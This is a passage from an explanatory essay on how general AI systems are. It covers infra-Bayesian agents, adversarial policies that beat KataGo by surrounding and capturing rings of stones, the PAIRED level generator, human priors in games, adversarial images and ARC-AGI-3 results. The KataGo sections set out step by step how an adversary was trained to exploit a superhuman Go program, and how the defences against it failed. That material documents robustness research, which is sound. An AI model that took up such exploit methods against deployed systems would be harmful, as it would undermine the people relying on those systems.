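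When the agent made its original plan, it wasn't indifferent between the two answers. The tails outcome, which can no longer happen, contributed 0.5 to the plan's expected reward in the first world and 0.25 in the second. If the agent keeps these amounts in its calculation, saying "heads" has a total value of 1 in the first world and 0.25 in the second, while saying "tails" has a total value of 0.5 in the first and 0.75 in the second. The worst case is 0.25 for "heads" and 0.5 for "tails", so the agent says "tails". Each member of the set therefore has a probability distribution and an offset that records value from outcomes the agent has ruled out. The offset keeps later decisions consistent with the original plan.

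### Murphy as a predictor

Because Murphy sees the policy before choosing the world, the same method can represent predictors. For Newcomb's problem, the agent considers one world where one-boxing is predicted and the box is full, and another where two-boxing is predicted and the box is empty. Diffractor and Vanessa add a rule that an agent who contradicts the prediction gets an infinite reward, which they call Nirvana. Murphy picks the world that gives the agent the least reward, so he always picks the one where the prediction is right. One-boxing is then worth $1,000,000 and two-boxing $1,000, so the agent takes one box.

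The infinite reward serves only to exclude inconsistent worlds. A later part of Gelb's series, *Formalizing Newcombian problems with fuzzy infra-Bayesianism*, instead excludes them by letting the probabilities in such a world add up to less than 1. In either version, someone has to give the agent the hypothesis that a predictor is present. But if the agent considers this hypothesis alongside others, it can learn whether a predictor is present by playing repeatedly.

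The method fails in one version of Newcomb's problem, where both boxes are transparent and a perfect predictor fills the large box only if the agent would take it alone on seeing it full. Even if the agent intends to do that, Murphy can pick the world in which the predictor expects it to take both boxes. The large box is then empty, so the agent can't prove the prediction wrong, and it comes to expect an empty box whatever its policy is. *Formalizing Newcombian problems with fuzzy infra-Bayesianism* shows that small errors by the predictor solve this problem if the agent plays often enough. The predictor then sometimes fills the large box by mistake, and the agent can contradict the prediction by taking only that box.

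The guarantees for infra-Bayesian learners are still limited. *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* (2023) called the general ones "pretty weak". Kosoy (2024), in *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*, proved regret bounds for bandits, which are problems where an agent repeatedly picks one of several "arms" and sees only that arm's result. In this version, each arm has a set of possible distributions over results, and an adversary picks one of them in each round. Regret is how far the learner's reward falls short of what it could guarantee if it knew the sets but not the adversary's choices.

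Learning can also take too much computing time. In *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, Kosoy and Pathak (2026) found a special case in which a learner runs in polynomial time and its regret grows roughly as the square root of the number of rounds. They also proved that several slightly more general cases are NP-hard, so no polynomial-time method can solve them unless P = NP.

### Testing an infra-Bayesian agent

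Aryal and colleagues built the first working infra-Bayesian reinforcement learner, for problems with a few possible outcomes and no changing state. They first checked that it reduces to an ordinary Bayesian agent when each hypothesis contains a single probability distribution, and the two agents behaved identically in four simple bandit problems.

In the next test, the first arm paid 1 with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, and the second with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. The probabilities could change every round, and an adversary might be choosing them. The infra-Bayesian agent always pulled the second arm, which guaranteed an average of at least 0.4. A Bayesian who was certain that the probabilities were, say, 0.7 and 0.4 would choose the first arm and could end up with an average of 0.3. But Aryal and colleagues point out that a Bayesian with a uniform prior would also choose the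 second arm. The infra-Bayesian agent keeps pulling the second arm even if the first pays more for a long time, which makes sense only if past payouts may not predict future ones.

For Newcomb's problem, the researchers put $1 in the transparent box and either $10 or nothing in the opaque one, and varied the predictor's accuracy. One-boxing is better when the accuracy is above 55%. The agent consistently chose the best policy, and the same method worked in Death in Damascus and a coordination game. In the Newcomb test, however, the agent was given the whole payoff table and the predictor's accuracy, so it had nothing to learn. A program that calculated the ordinary expected reward of each policy from the same information would also choose correctly. The test therefore shows that the agent can calculate the right answer, but not that it could discover a predictor by itself.

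The last test involved learning and a possible catastrophe. One arm gave a reward of 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the agent didn't know which was which. In a risky world, but not in a safe one, the arm that gave rewards more often also had a small chance of losing the agent 1,000 points. The infra-Bayesian agent didn't assign a probability to the world being risky, while each Bayesian agent started with a prior of either 1% or 99%. Aryal and colleagues measured regret against the best policy for someone who knew the true world.

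| Share of risky worlds | Agent | Catastrophe rate | Median regret | 95th percentile of regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 0.04 | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior of 99% | 0.04 | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior of 1% | 0.65 | 609.6 | 960 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0 | 39.6 | 40 |
| 1% | Bayesian, prior of 1% | 0.015 | 0.4 | 4.8 |

The figures fit runs of 100 pulls in which each pull of the dangerous arm has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe. On average, pulling that arm yields 9.6 points less than pulling the other one. The Bayesian with the wrong prior seems to have kept pulling the dangerous arm until its first catastrophe, which would happen within 100 pulls about 63% of the time. Thompson sampling barely helped, with a catastrophe rate of 0.645. A Bayesian with the correct prior did exactly as well as the infra-Bayesian agent, so the infra-Bayesian agent's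 advantage came from not needing a good prior.

In mostly safe worlds, the infra-Bayesian agent typically chose the worse arm 99 times out of 100 and lost 0.4 points each time. It avoided the arm it needed to try to find out whether the world was safe, much as AIXI with a dogmatic prior never checks whether hell exists. Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that the agent's regret remains linear, meaning that its losses would keep growing in proportion to the number of rounds. They also haven't yet extended the method to large sets of hypotheses, continuous states or decisions with several steps.

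Whether this caution is worthwhile depends on how common risky worlds are. Pulling the higher-reward arm gains 0.4 points in a safe world and loses 9.6 in a risky one, so avoiding it is better on average if more than 4% of worlds are risky. We can't learn from the simulation whether the real figure is above 4%, because the researchers set it to 99% in one test and 1% in the other. They showed that a wrong prior can be disastrous and how much reward an agent gives up to guard against one.

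The experiments with predictors and copies also show that standard learners can fail in policy-dependent environments, but they do not show how often learners will encounter such environments. Bell and colleagues think these environments are common wherever AI systems deal with people or with each other, but expect most to be only partly policy-dependent. For example, most of a self-driving car's surroundings respond to what the car does, not to its reputation.

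## Opponents and level generators that search for failures

Researchers designed the difficult environments in these experiments by hand. A program can also search for situations in which a particular agent does badly. In some studies the program trains an opponent for a game-playing AI, and in others it builds levels for an agent to practise on.

### Training an opponent to beat KataGo

The best-known example is from Go, a board game in which two players take turns placing stones to surround territory. A player captures a group of enemy stones by occupying all the empty points next to it, called its liberties.

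In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo learned by playing against itself. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates who will win, and a search through possible continuations then improves on these suggestions. The amount of search is measured in "visits", roughly the number of positions KataGo examines before each move. The researchers estimate that KataGo is much stronger than the best human players when it uses 4,096 visits.

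The attackers could run KataGo's network on any position, as anyone who downloads the program can, but they didn't use its internal weights. They trained their own program, the adversary, like this:

1. The adversary starts with a random network and plays against a fixed copy of KataGo.
2. It learns only from its own moves, since the aim is to exploit KataGo and not to imitate it.
3. When it looks ahead, it uses KataGo's network to forecast KataGo's replies.
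4. Once it wins often enough, it moves on to a stronger opponent, either a later version of KataGo or one that searches more.

During a game, the adversary can only place stones or pass, like any other player. Wang and colleagues limited it this way because an attacker that could dictate KataGo's moves could make it resign, and nobody would learn anything from the result.

The first adversary exploited a technicality in the scoring rules. A game of Go ends when both players pass, and under the rules KataGo was trained on, a player gets no points for territory that still contains a few hopeless enemy stones. KataGo without search passed too early and lost 99.9% of games against the adversary. Training the adversary took 0.13% as much computing as training KataGo. The researchers then stopped KataGo from passing until it was safe, and the adversary lost all of its next 1,000 games.

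They repeated the training against the patched version, using about 14% as much computing as KataGo's own training. This time the adversary found a weakness in how KataGo plays. It sets up a group of stones, gets KataGo to surround them with a large ring, and then captures the ring. It won all 1,048 games against the patched KataGo playing without search, and 97% of games against the ordinary version playing with 4,096 visits. Even with ten million visits, which take over an hour per move on a high-end home computer, KataGo lost 36 of 50 games. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at over 99% for most of the game, often until one move before it lost the ring.

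The adversary beats KataGo, but it is a poor Go player and loses to human amateurs. Wang and colleagues wanted this combination because an adversary that won by playing better Go would just have been a stronger Go program, and its wins wouldn't have revealed any specific weakness in KataGo.

People can also use the trick. One of the researchers, a Go expert, studied the adversary's games and then won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server, without help from a computer. He also won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start, which would make a human professional practically certain to beat anyone. Others have since beaten several more Go programs the same way. KataGo had been in wide use since 2019, and as far as the researchers know, nobody had exploited the weakness before.

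### Counting round in circles

David Wu, who created KataGo, offered an explanation in the forum discussion *Ars Technica article about go*, under the username lightvector. He suspects that the network has learned to judge whether a group is safe by something like starting anywhere in the group, walking along it in every direction and adding up the liberties until it reaches the ends. A ring has no ends, so this method keeps counting the same liberties again. If a ring with six liberties is in a race with a group that has ten, the ring is losing, but after three laps the count would be 18 and the ring would look safe.

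Wu calls this an oversimplification. He adds that such a method gives the right answer in more than 99.9% of positions in natural games, so self-play puts little pressure on the network to learn a better one. For the same reason, the problem would barely show up in a test of average performance in ordinary games.

### Three attempts at a defence

KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of its practice games from positions in which the attack was under way. The original adversary soon stopped winning. But when Wang and colleagues trained the adversary further against the improved KataGo, it won 47% of games at 4,096 visits, again by capturing a ring.

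In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested this defence on later versions of KataGo and tried two others. In one, they alternated between training the adversary and training KataGo for nine rounds, with 18% of KataGo's practice games played against the latest adversary. In the other, they changed the network's architecture. KataGo's convolutional network processes the board in small neighbourhoods, and some people suspected that this made it hard to recognise a large ring. One reader, commenting on *Even superhuman Go AIs have surprising failure modes*, compared retraining such a network to squeezing a balloon, because the weakness just moves elsewhere. Tseng and colleagues therefore trained a Go program that used a vision transformer, which doesn't have this restriction. It played at the level of top humans when given enough search.

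All three defences worked well against the original adversary, but none withstood new ones. The table shows how often adversaries trained against the defended programs won. The 27% figure comes from the researchers' summary, *Beyond the Board*.

| Defended program | Visits per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 65,536 | 27% |
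| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds, against the ninth adversary | 65,536 | 42% |
| After nine rounds, against a separately trained adversary | 512 | 81% |
| After nine rounds, against a separately trained adversary | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

All of these adversaries captured rings, which differed in size and in the stones they enclosed. The differences are subtle to a human player and don't make the attack much harder to stop. One further adversary found a new "gift attack", in which KataGo gives up two stones for no good reason and then can't recapture because the rules forbid repeating an earlier position. This adversary won 91% of games against KataGo at 512 visits, but fewer when KataGo searched more. The gift attack is also hard for people to learn, according to the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*.

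The defences did increase the computing needed for a successful attack. At 4,096 visits, the separately trained adversary in the table hardly ever won, while the original adversary had beaten an undefended KataGo almost every time. Defending against an attack that doesn't change also takes little computing. Over the nine rounds, finding new attacks took 18 times as much computing as learning to stop them.

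### KataGo in 2025 and 2026

Later work has reduced the problem but not removed it. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) combines convolutional and transformer layers, and reports that this lowered the attack probability against an adversary program from 70% to 24%. However, each of Tseng and colleagues' defences also did well until someone trained a new adversary against it.

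In Go Magic's interview *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, Wu says that KataGo now correctly evaluates the vast majority of the positions it used to get wrong, because it has trained on many more examples. He still considers the underlying research problem unsolved, because rings of stones can differ in so many ways that some combination will always be missing from the training data.

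KataGo itself moved to transformers in 2026. AI Sensei reported in *Transformers are here better analysis for everyone* that the new networks gave its customers significantly stronger analysis, with fewer mistakes in complicated fights. However, the adversaries beat earlier versions of KataGo that were already superhuman in ordinary fights.

A match in July 2026 shows how much the two kinds of strength differ. Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat KataGo by two games to one with a two-stone head start, as 观察者网 reported in *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026). Shin had five hours of thinking time, and KataGo had 20 seconds per move. He won the deciding game by securing territory and avoiding fights. People in the Go world had thought that winning even one game would be a success. The expert who used the ring trick won after giving a KataGo bot a nine-stone head start. The gap is very large,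 though the comparison isn't exact because the versions and time limits differed.

### A missing concept or a player that can't adapt

We can read KataGo's defeats as evidence that it lacks a concept that human players have. Amateurs easily defend against the attack. Wu says in the interview that ring-shaped groups can confuse people at first too, but that they usually understand the idea after a few examples. KataGo needed a great many examples and still failed on variations. Other networks make the same error. The adversary trained only against KataGo, but it still won 6% of games against another strong program, Leela Zero, and 3.5% against a third, ELF OpenGo. These rates are low, but an adversary that amateurs can beat should win almost none of these games.

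Another reading is that KataGo lost because it couldn't adapt. Wang and colleagues assumed an opponent with a fixed policy, and their adversary could play against it for the equivalent of more than 2,000 days on one graphics processor. Nobody can practise this way against a person. Perfect play is out of reach in a game as complex as Go, so any player has weaknesses, and a human champion might also lose to an opponent who could practise against an exact, unchanging copy of them. But a real champion who lost a ring of stones twice would start watching out for rings. KataGo can't do that, because it doesn't learn from one game to the next. Tseng and colleagues suggest letting the defender update while an adversary is still looking for a weakness.

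The two explanations are partly compatible, since a missing concept explains why KataGo loses to a ring the first time and a fixed policy explains why it keeps losing. But they imply different results for a KataGo that can learn from its defeats. If the fixed policy were the main problem, a few updates should protect it against rings in general. The nine rounds of training tested this slowly, and afterwards KataGo still lost to rings that a human would consider more of the same. This favours the missing concept. However, a defender that learns during play might not need the concept if it can patch each variation faster than attackers find the next one, and the 18-to-1 difference in computing suggests that this could work.

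Either way, the defeats count against KataGo because ordinary players can save the ring just by understanding correctly when a group is safe. If no player could have saved it, losing it would not have been evidence against KataGo.

### Why a hostile level generator builds impossible levels

The same issue comes up when researchers search for hard environments to *train* an agent on. In *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020) start with a simulator that leaves some features open, such as the positions of the walls in a maze. A second program, the generator, fills them in to produce levels for the agent. The researchers hope the agent will then cope with levels that nobody thought to include.

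A generator that places walls at random almost never produces anything like a real maze. If it is instead rewarded when the agent does badly, it learns to wall off the goal, which gives it the best possible score whatever the agent does. The agent then learns nothing, because every route it tries earns zero reward. Using whole populations of agents and hostile generators did not help much in Dennis and colleagues' experiments.

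We could forbid levels with walled-off goals, but in other simulators it is harder to tell in advance which levels are impossible. In another experiment, the generator pushed on the joints of a simulated one-legged robot that was learning to hop. Dennis and colleagues limited the strength of these pushes at first, then gradually raised the limit. Once a purely hostile generator could push as hard as the robot, the robot's reward fell to zero and stayed there.

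### A second agent as a check

Dennis and colleagues' solution, PAIRED, adds a second learning agent. They call the agent they want to train the protagonist and the other one the antagonist. Training repeats these steps:

1. The generator builds a level by placing the agent's starting point, then the goal, then the walls one at a time.
2. The protagonist and the antagonist each attempt the level several times, separately.
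3. The program estimates the protagonist's regret as the antagonist's best score minus the protagonist's average score.
4. Reinforcement learning adjusts all three. The generator and the antagonist are rewarded for high regret, and the protagonist for low regret.

Suppose that an agent scores up to 1 for reaching the goal, less if it takes longer, and 0 if it never arrives. The generator can choose between four levels:

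| Level | Protagonist's average | Antagonist's best | Hostile generator's reward | PAIRED generator's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open room | 0.9 | 0.9 | −0.9 | 0 |
| Short detour | 0.2 | 0.9 | −0.2 | 0.7 |
| Long maze | 0 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Walled-off goal | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At first, a hostile generator gets the same reward from the long maze and the walled-off goal, but only the walled-off goal is certain to keep giving that reward as the protagonist improves. The PAIRED generator gets no reward from the walled-off goal, because the antagonist fails there too. It gets the most from the short detour, because the antagonist scores more on quick routes. It therefore tends to pick the *easiest* level that the antagonist can solve and the protagonist can't. Once the protagonist averages 0.9 on the detour, the regret there drops to zero and the long maze becomes the best choice. The levels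 get harder as the protagonist improves, without anyone having to set the difficulty.

Dennis and colleagues prove that if the protagonist does the best it can against the generator and antagonist, and those two as a team do the best they can against it, the protagonist has the policy with the lowest worst-case regret. They also prove that such a policy succeeds on every level where success is possible, provided that a single policy can do this and that successes and failures are clearly separated in reward. For example, if successes earn rewards between 0.8 and 1 and failures between 0 and 0.1, an impossible level cannot cause a regret above 0.1. Failing a possible level causes a regret of at least 0.7, so minimizing worst-case regret means avoiding those failures first. A policy chosen for its worst-case *reward* lacks this guarantee, because one impossible level makes the worst case equally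 bad for every policy and leaves no reason to prefer one that solves the other levels.

The proofs don't guarantee that training will reach this point, and according to the paper, several agents learning at once may never settle. The estimate of regret also depends on how good the antagonist is. If neither agent can solve the long maze yet, the generator gets no reward for it, just as with the walled-off goal.

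PAIRED's antagonist starts with a random network, like the protagonist, and practises on the same levels. When it solves a level, that is some evidence that an agent of this kind can learn to do so. If the antagonist instead had a map of every maze, like the program in Legg's proof that already contains the answer, every solvable level would look like a fair demand on the protagonist. Whether an agent can learn to solve a level is easier to check than whether a decision problem is fair, since researchers only have to run the antagonist.

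### Performance on unseen levels

To find out whether this training helps elsewhere, Dennis and colleagues tested the agents on mazes that people had designed and that the agents had never seen. They trained each type of agent five times and gave each trained agent ten attempts per maze. All methods did well on simple layouts. The differences appeared on the hardest two:

| Training levels | Success in "Labyrinth" | Success in "Maze" |
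|---|---|---|
| Random | 0% | 0% |
| Hostile generator | 10% | 0% |
| PAIRED | 40% | 18% |

An 18% success rate over 50 attempts per maze is nine successes, so PAIRED's agents still failed most of the time. But the generator had no instructions to build mazes, and random placement would hardly ever have produced one. The robot experiment gave a similar result. PAIRED kept the pushes at a level the robot could handle, and the robot it trained coped better with unfamiliar combinations of weight and friction than one trained by the hostile generator.

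The Go experiments are less encouraging about hard training in general. Nine rounds of difficult opponents made KataGo reliable against opponents it had already faced, but only partly protected it against a new one. But the two tests measure different things, because the designers of "Labyrinth" weren't trying to defeat a particular agent, whereas Tseng and colleagues trained their new adversary against the finished defender. Practice on hard levels can therefore prepare an agent well for an unusual environment and still leave it vulnerable in an adversarial one.

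### Regret that the agent can't remove

Estimated regret can be high even when there is nothing to learn. For example, a corridor might fork, with the goal hidden on one side and a door that locks behind the agent, much like Kosoy's mirror-image traps. If the generator is equally likely to put the goal on either side, no agent can do better than guess, so the protagonist averages 0.5. The antagonist guesses too, but PAIRED counts only its best attempt. With four attempts, it has a 15/16 chance of guessing right at least once. The estimated regret is therefore about 0.44 on average, although the agents are equally good and neither can improve.

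A generator that maximises regret would select this fork over a maze with a regret of 0.3 that the protagonist could learn to solve. It could keep selecting forks indefinitely while the protagonist stops improving. The antagonist sometimes passes this level, but only by luck. A hard level is useful only if another agent can pass it because of something it has learned.

Regret is hard to estimate, even where it is the right thing to maximise. Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation*, argue that existing estimates fail to identify challenging levels. It is also difficult to tell which of the generator's decisions made a level hard. In PAIRED, the generator may place dozens of walls before it receives a single reward for all of them. Both problems get worse in larger environments. Mead and colleagues give the generator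 more frequent feedback and use a new estimate of regret, Maximised Negative Advantage. In their experiments, the new estimate beat existing ones, and using it with the more frequent feedback consistently outperformed earlier methods, with the largest gains in large environments. *TRACED* (2025) also proposes a new way to approximate regret.

Other recent work widens the search. *Beyond Fixed Tasks* (2025) generates the agent's task together with the level, so the agent doesn't practise the same task in every level. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) applies the idea to agents that remain competent in a new environment but pursue the wrong goal there. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MAESTRO, which picks a level and an opponent together because an opponent may be dangerous only in certain levels. It also describes MADRID, which looks for situations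 that an already trained game-playing agent handles badly, without having to train an opponent.

All these generators can vary only the features their developers made adjustable. PAIRED can put a wall anywhere in the maze, but it can't produce a level in which walls are safe to walk through and open floor is not. Walls work the same way in every maze it generates, so an agent trained on these mazes never has to find out what a wall does in a new one.

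## People and AI models under unfamiliar rules

People make assumptions like this too. Before they press a button in a new video game, they usually expect walls to be solid, keys to open doors and spikes to hurt. These expectations are right so often that we can't easily tell how much of a person's success at a new task comes from learning and how much from the task's resemblance to old ones. To find out, researchers have to remove the resemblances.

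### A game with its clues removed

Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, built a browser game in which a character climbs ladders between platforms, fetches a key and takes it to a door, avoiding spikes and an angry pink creature. They then made several altered versions that kept the layout and the shortest route, but each hid or changed something players normally rely on. They recruited a different group of 120 people online for each version and told them to finish as quickly as possible using the arrow keys, without explaining the goal.

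| Version | Average time (minutes) | Average deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| Ladders need an unusual sequence of key presses | 3.6 | 6 |
| Objects and ladders look like plain blocks | 4.3 | 11.1 |
| Empty space looks like platforms and ladders | 4.7 | 10.7 |
| Pictures mislead, with coins and ice cream for dangers | 6.1 | 13.7 |
| Empty space is disguised, and no two platforms or ladders look alike | 7.6 | 14.8 |
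| Plain blocks are hidden among decoys | 7.7 | 20.2 |
| All these visual clues are hidden at once | 20 | 40 |

Reversing the arrow keys raised the average time to about three minutes, as did turning the screen sideways so that things fell to one side.

Nearly everyone who played the original game fetched the key before going to the door. When the key and door were both shown as plain blocks, only 42 of the 120 players reached the key first. Players could still see that the blocks were objects of some kind, and went to investigate them. Decoys removed that advantage and slowed players more than hiding what the objects were. Dubey and colleagues point out that the most important expectations are also the earliest to develop. Infants have a basic notion of objects at two months, but don't recognise individual objects quickly and accurately until around 18 to 24 months.

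With all the visual clues hidden, the players' paths became almost random. So many people gave up that the researchers raised the payment from $1 to $2.25, and many participants said they could finish only by memorising the game. The researchers then made a version that also reversed gravity and scrambled the keys, and they found it extremely hard to finish even though they had played an earlier version hundreds of times.

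For comparison, Dubey and colleagues tested a reinforcement learning program that seeks out situations it can't yet predict. The main game was too hard for it, so they used a smaller one. Forty people finished this game in just under a minute, with about 3,000 inputs, and another forty took two minutes and 6,500 inputs when new textures hid what everything was. The program needed about 4 million inputs in both cases. Decoys and disguised platforms didn't affect it, but it took nearly twice as long when similar things no longer looked alike. The researchers think this is because its convolutional network is built to treat things that look alike as behaving alike. The program's figures include only successful runs.

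The program performed steadily because it relied little on prior expectations, which doesn't make it more general than people. Even without their usual clues, people needed about 600 times fewer inputs than the program. LeCun and Hassabis could therefore each cite the experiment in their dispute over whether human intelligence is general. People's speed depends heavily on the world looking familiar, but they can also learn in an unfamiliar one as long as some regularities remain. In the 20-minute version, for example, objects still fell downwards and the left arrow still moved the character left.

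Expectations can also stop people from looking for something better. In another of Dubey and colleagues' games, a robot and a princess stood in an open space that contained hidden rewards. All 30 participants assumed the princess was the goal and went straight to her, which ended the game. An agent that moved at random collected almost four times as much reward.

### Pictures altered to fool machines

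None of these games was adversarial, because nobody had searched for the weaknesses of a particular player. Researchers can't practise against a copy of a person, as they did with KataGo, but they can attack a machine and then check whether the same attack affects people.

Image classifiers are easy to attack. A program with access to a classifier can work out which tiny changes to the pixels would make the classifier label a picture of a cat as a dog. To most people, the picture still looks like a cat. This seems to show that people see in a more general way than machines do.

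Adversarial images can mislead people as well as AI models, so the difference between them is partly one of degree. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018), Elsayed and colleagues showed people altered pictures for less than a tenth of a second and asked them to choose between two labels. The alterations made people more likely to choose the label the attack targeted. Adding the same pattern of changes upside down didn't have this effect, so the cause wasn't simply that the pictures were harder to see.

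Veerabadran and colleagues gave people more time in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (2023). They altered a picture in two ways, each aimed at a different label, and asked, for example, which version looked more like a cat. Neither version looked more like a cat, and people typically felt they were guessing. Yet they chose the version aimed at "cat" more often than chance, even when no pixel had changed by more than 2 steps on a scale of 0 to 255.

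These shifts are small compared with the effect on machines, and the forced choice makes them easier to detect. Nobody in the second experiment mistook the picture for a cat. But the attacks were designed to exploit the weaknesses of machines, not those of the people tested, so we can't tell from the results how well people would resist an attack designed for them.

### Familiar tasks with one convention changed

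Language models pose a different problem because their training data covers almost every familiar task. A model that adds correctly might be following the rules of addition or relying on sums in that data. One way to tell which is to change a convention but keep the logic. In ordinary arithmetic, 45 + 36 is 81. In base 9, where we carry at nine instead of ten, it is 82. Someone who understands carrying has to change only one number in the procedure.

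Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, applied this idea to eleven kinds of task. In chess, they swapped the starting positions of the knights and bishops and asked whether an opening was legal. In programming, they used a version of Python that numbers list positions from one instead of zero. They also asked simple questions to check that the models had understood each new convention. GPT-4 and the other models of the time usually did better than chance under the new conventions, but consistently worse than under the usual ones. An obscure programming language can serve the same purpose, since it requires familiar reasoning in a notation that appears in few training texts.

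This drop is good evidence that some of the original performance depended on the familiar convention. It is much weaker evidence that the model can't reason, because people also slow down in base 9, and the players in Dubey and colleagues' study took more than twice as long without the pictures. To judge generality, we also need to know whether the learner recovers with experience and how much it needs. We can measure this with a game that has several levels, but not with a single question in base 9.

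### Games without instructions

The best-known test of this kind is ARC-AGI-3, a set of 135 games that ARC Prize (2026) launched on March 25, 2026. Chollet co-founded ARC Prize, and the test follows his view that intelligence is how efficiently a system acquires new skills.

The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes games in which the player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. Each game allows some combination of five keys, an undo command and clicking on a cell. Nothing moves between turns, so quick reflexes don't help. The player has to discover what the actions do and what counts as winning. The first level is easy and serves as a tutorial, and later levels combine what the player has learned.

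The designers limited the games to what psychologists call core knowledge, such as the ideas that objects persist, shapes can be symmetrical, things fall and bounce, and some objects pursue goals. They left out letters, numbers, recognisable pictures and conventions such as green for "go". They also tested whether the games were different enough from each other. If one program could solve two games and was at most half as long as two separate solutions combined, the games probably shared too much.

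AI models and people get the same brief instructions. The prompt begins, "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win." It then describes how to submit an action, and players also learn which actions are available. Nobody tells the players that the game is an AI test.

### How the designers measured people

The foundation invited members of the public to a testing centre in San Francisco for 90-minute sessions. Participants received $115 to $140, plus $5 for every game they solved. About ten people tried each game, once each, for no more than 30 minutes. The foundation counts 486 participants and 414 candidate games, but ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* gives the number of participants as 458.

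Both accounts report that humans can solve 100% of the games. This means that at least two people completed every level of each game, which was a condition for including it, not that a typical person can solve them all. In ARC Prize's data for the 25 public games, people completed the game in 145 of 342 attempts, or 42%. All ten people who tried one game completed it, but only 2 of the 14 who tried another did.

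An AI's score depends on how many actions it uses. If the human baseline for a level is *h* actions and the AI takes *a*, it scores (*h*/*a*)² for that level, up to a cap slightly above 100%. With a baseline of 10, an AI that takes 20 actions scores 25% and one that takes 100 scores 1%. Later levels count for more. In a five-level game, the first has a weight of 1/15 and the last 5/15. An AI that completes only the first three of the five levels, with twice as many actions as the baseline on each, therefore scores 10% for the game.

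Critics objected to this method at the launch. One comment in lairv's thread *ARC-AGI-3* pointed out that the baseline was the *second-best* human player and that squaring made inefficient solutions look like near-total failures. ARC Prize later replaced the second-best player with the median, mainly because a lucky early choice could make the old baseline too strict, and reported that scores rose by about half a percentage point. The median includes only people who completed the level, so a score of 100% is still well above what an average visitor to the testing centre would get.

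### From below 1% to 100%

The best model at the launch, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%. Because of the squaring, an AI could solve the first level of every five-level game with three times the baseline number of actions and score only about 0.7%. The low score still reflected real failures. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* reported that the next models from OpenAI and Anthropic also stayed below 1%, and that the foundation had found recurring mistakes in 160 of their runs.

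The scores then rose quickly. The table gives results on games that developers can't see in advance. "Standard" means the model can carry forward only the notes it selects, and "adapter" means the provider's software also preserves the model's earlier reasoning.

| Date in 2026 | Model | Standard | Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
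| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| December | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| December | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | – |

The September results come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, which also reports that the model used fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels. The model wrote down each game's rules in its own shorthand and used them to plan. The December figures come from Faisal (2026), who reported them in *ARC Prize 2026* after the foundation published its annual results.

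Smaller systems have improved too. The foundation also runs a competition in which programs play without internet access on limited hardware. Faisal reports a winning score of 72.56%. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an entry that scored 75.56% on the competition's public leaderboard. Its agents try a few actions at a time to test a guess about the rules, and save confirmed rules and rejected guesses in files. The system doesn't train weights on the test games, so it keeps what it learns about a new game only in these files and in the text it is currently reading.

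Within months, the early scores proved to be a poor measure of what AI models could learn. In July, The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* called the model's 7.8% score "scandalous" for a system so good at mathematics and programming. Less than two months later, another OpenAI model was more efficient than most of the human players.

### A model that forgot its own reasoning

The early failure was partly due to the harness, the software that connected models to the games. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes two changes to it. According to IT之家's *OpenAI两项改进让GPT-5.6 Sol在AI基准ARC-AGI-3上提分188%* (2026), the official harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each turn. It also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters. When OpenAI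 kept the reasoning and summarised old messages instead of deleting them, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as much output.

In one game, no leading model on the leaderboard had got past the first level. With the new settings, GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six levels, as did 8 of 11 people. A person who lost all memory of their reasoning after every move would probably do badly too. According to The Decoder, Chollet accepted such settings as fair if every customer can use them and nobody developed them for this test, but he noted that they make it harder to compare providers.

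More elaborate harnesses can have larger effects. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues had models write each game's rules as a program, check the program against what had happened so far and use it to plan. Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 together reached 99% on the public games without any change to their weights. The system replayed low-scoring games with the second model and kept the better result, an opportunity the human players didn't have. NVIDIA (2026) used its own agent system to raise Claude Opus 5's score on public games from 30% to 100%.

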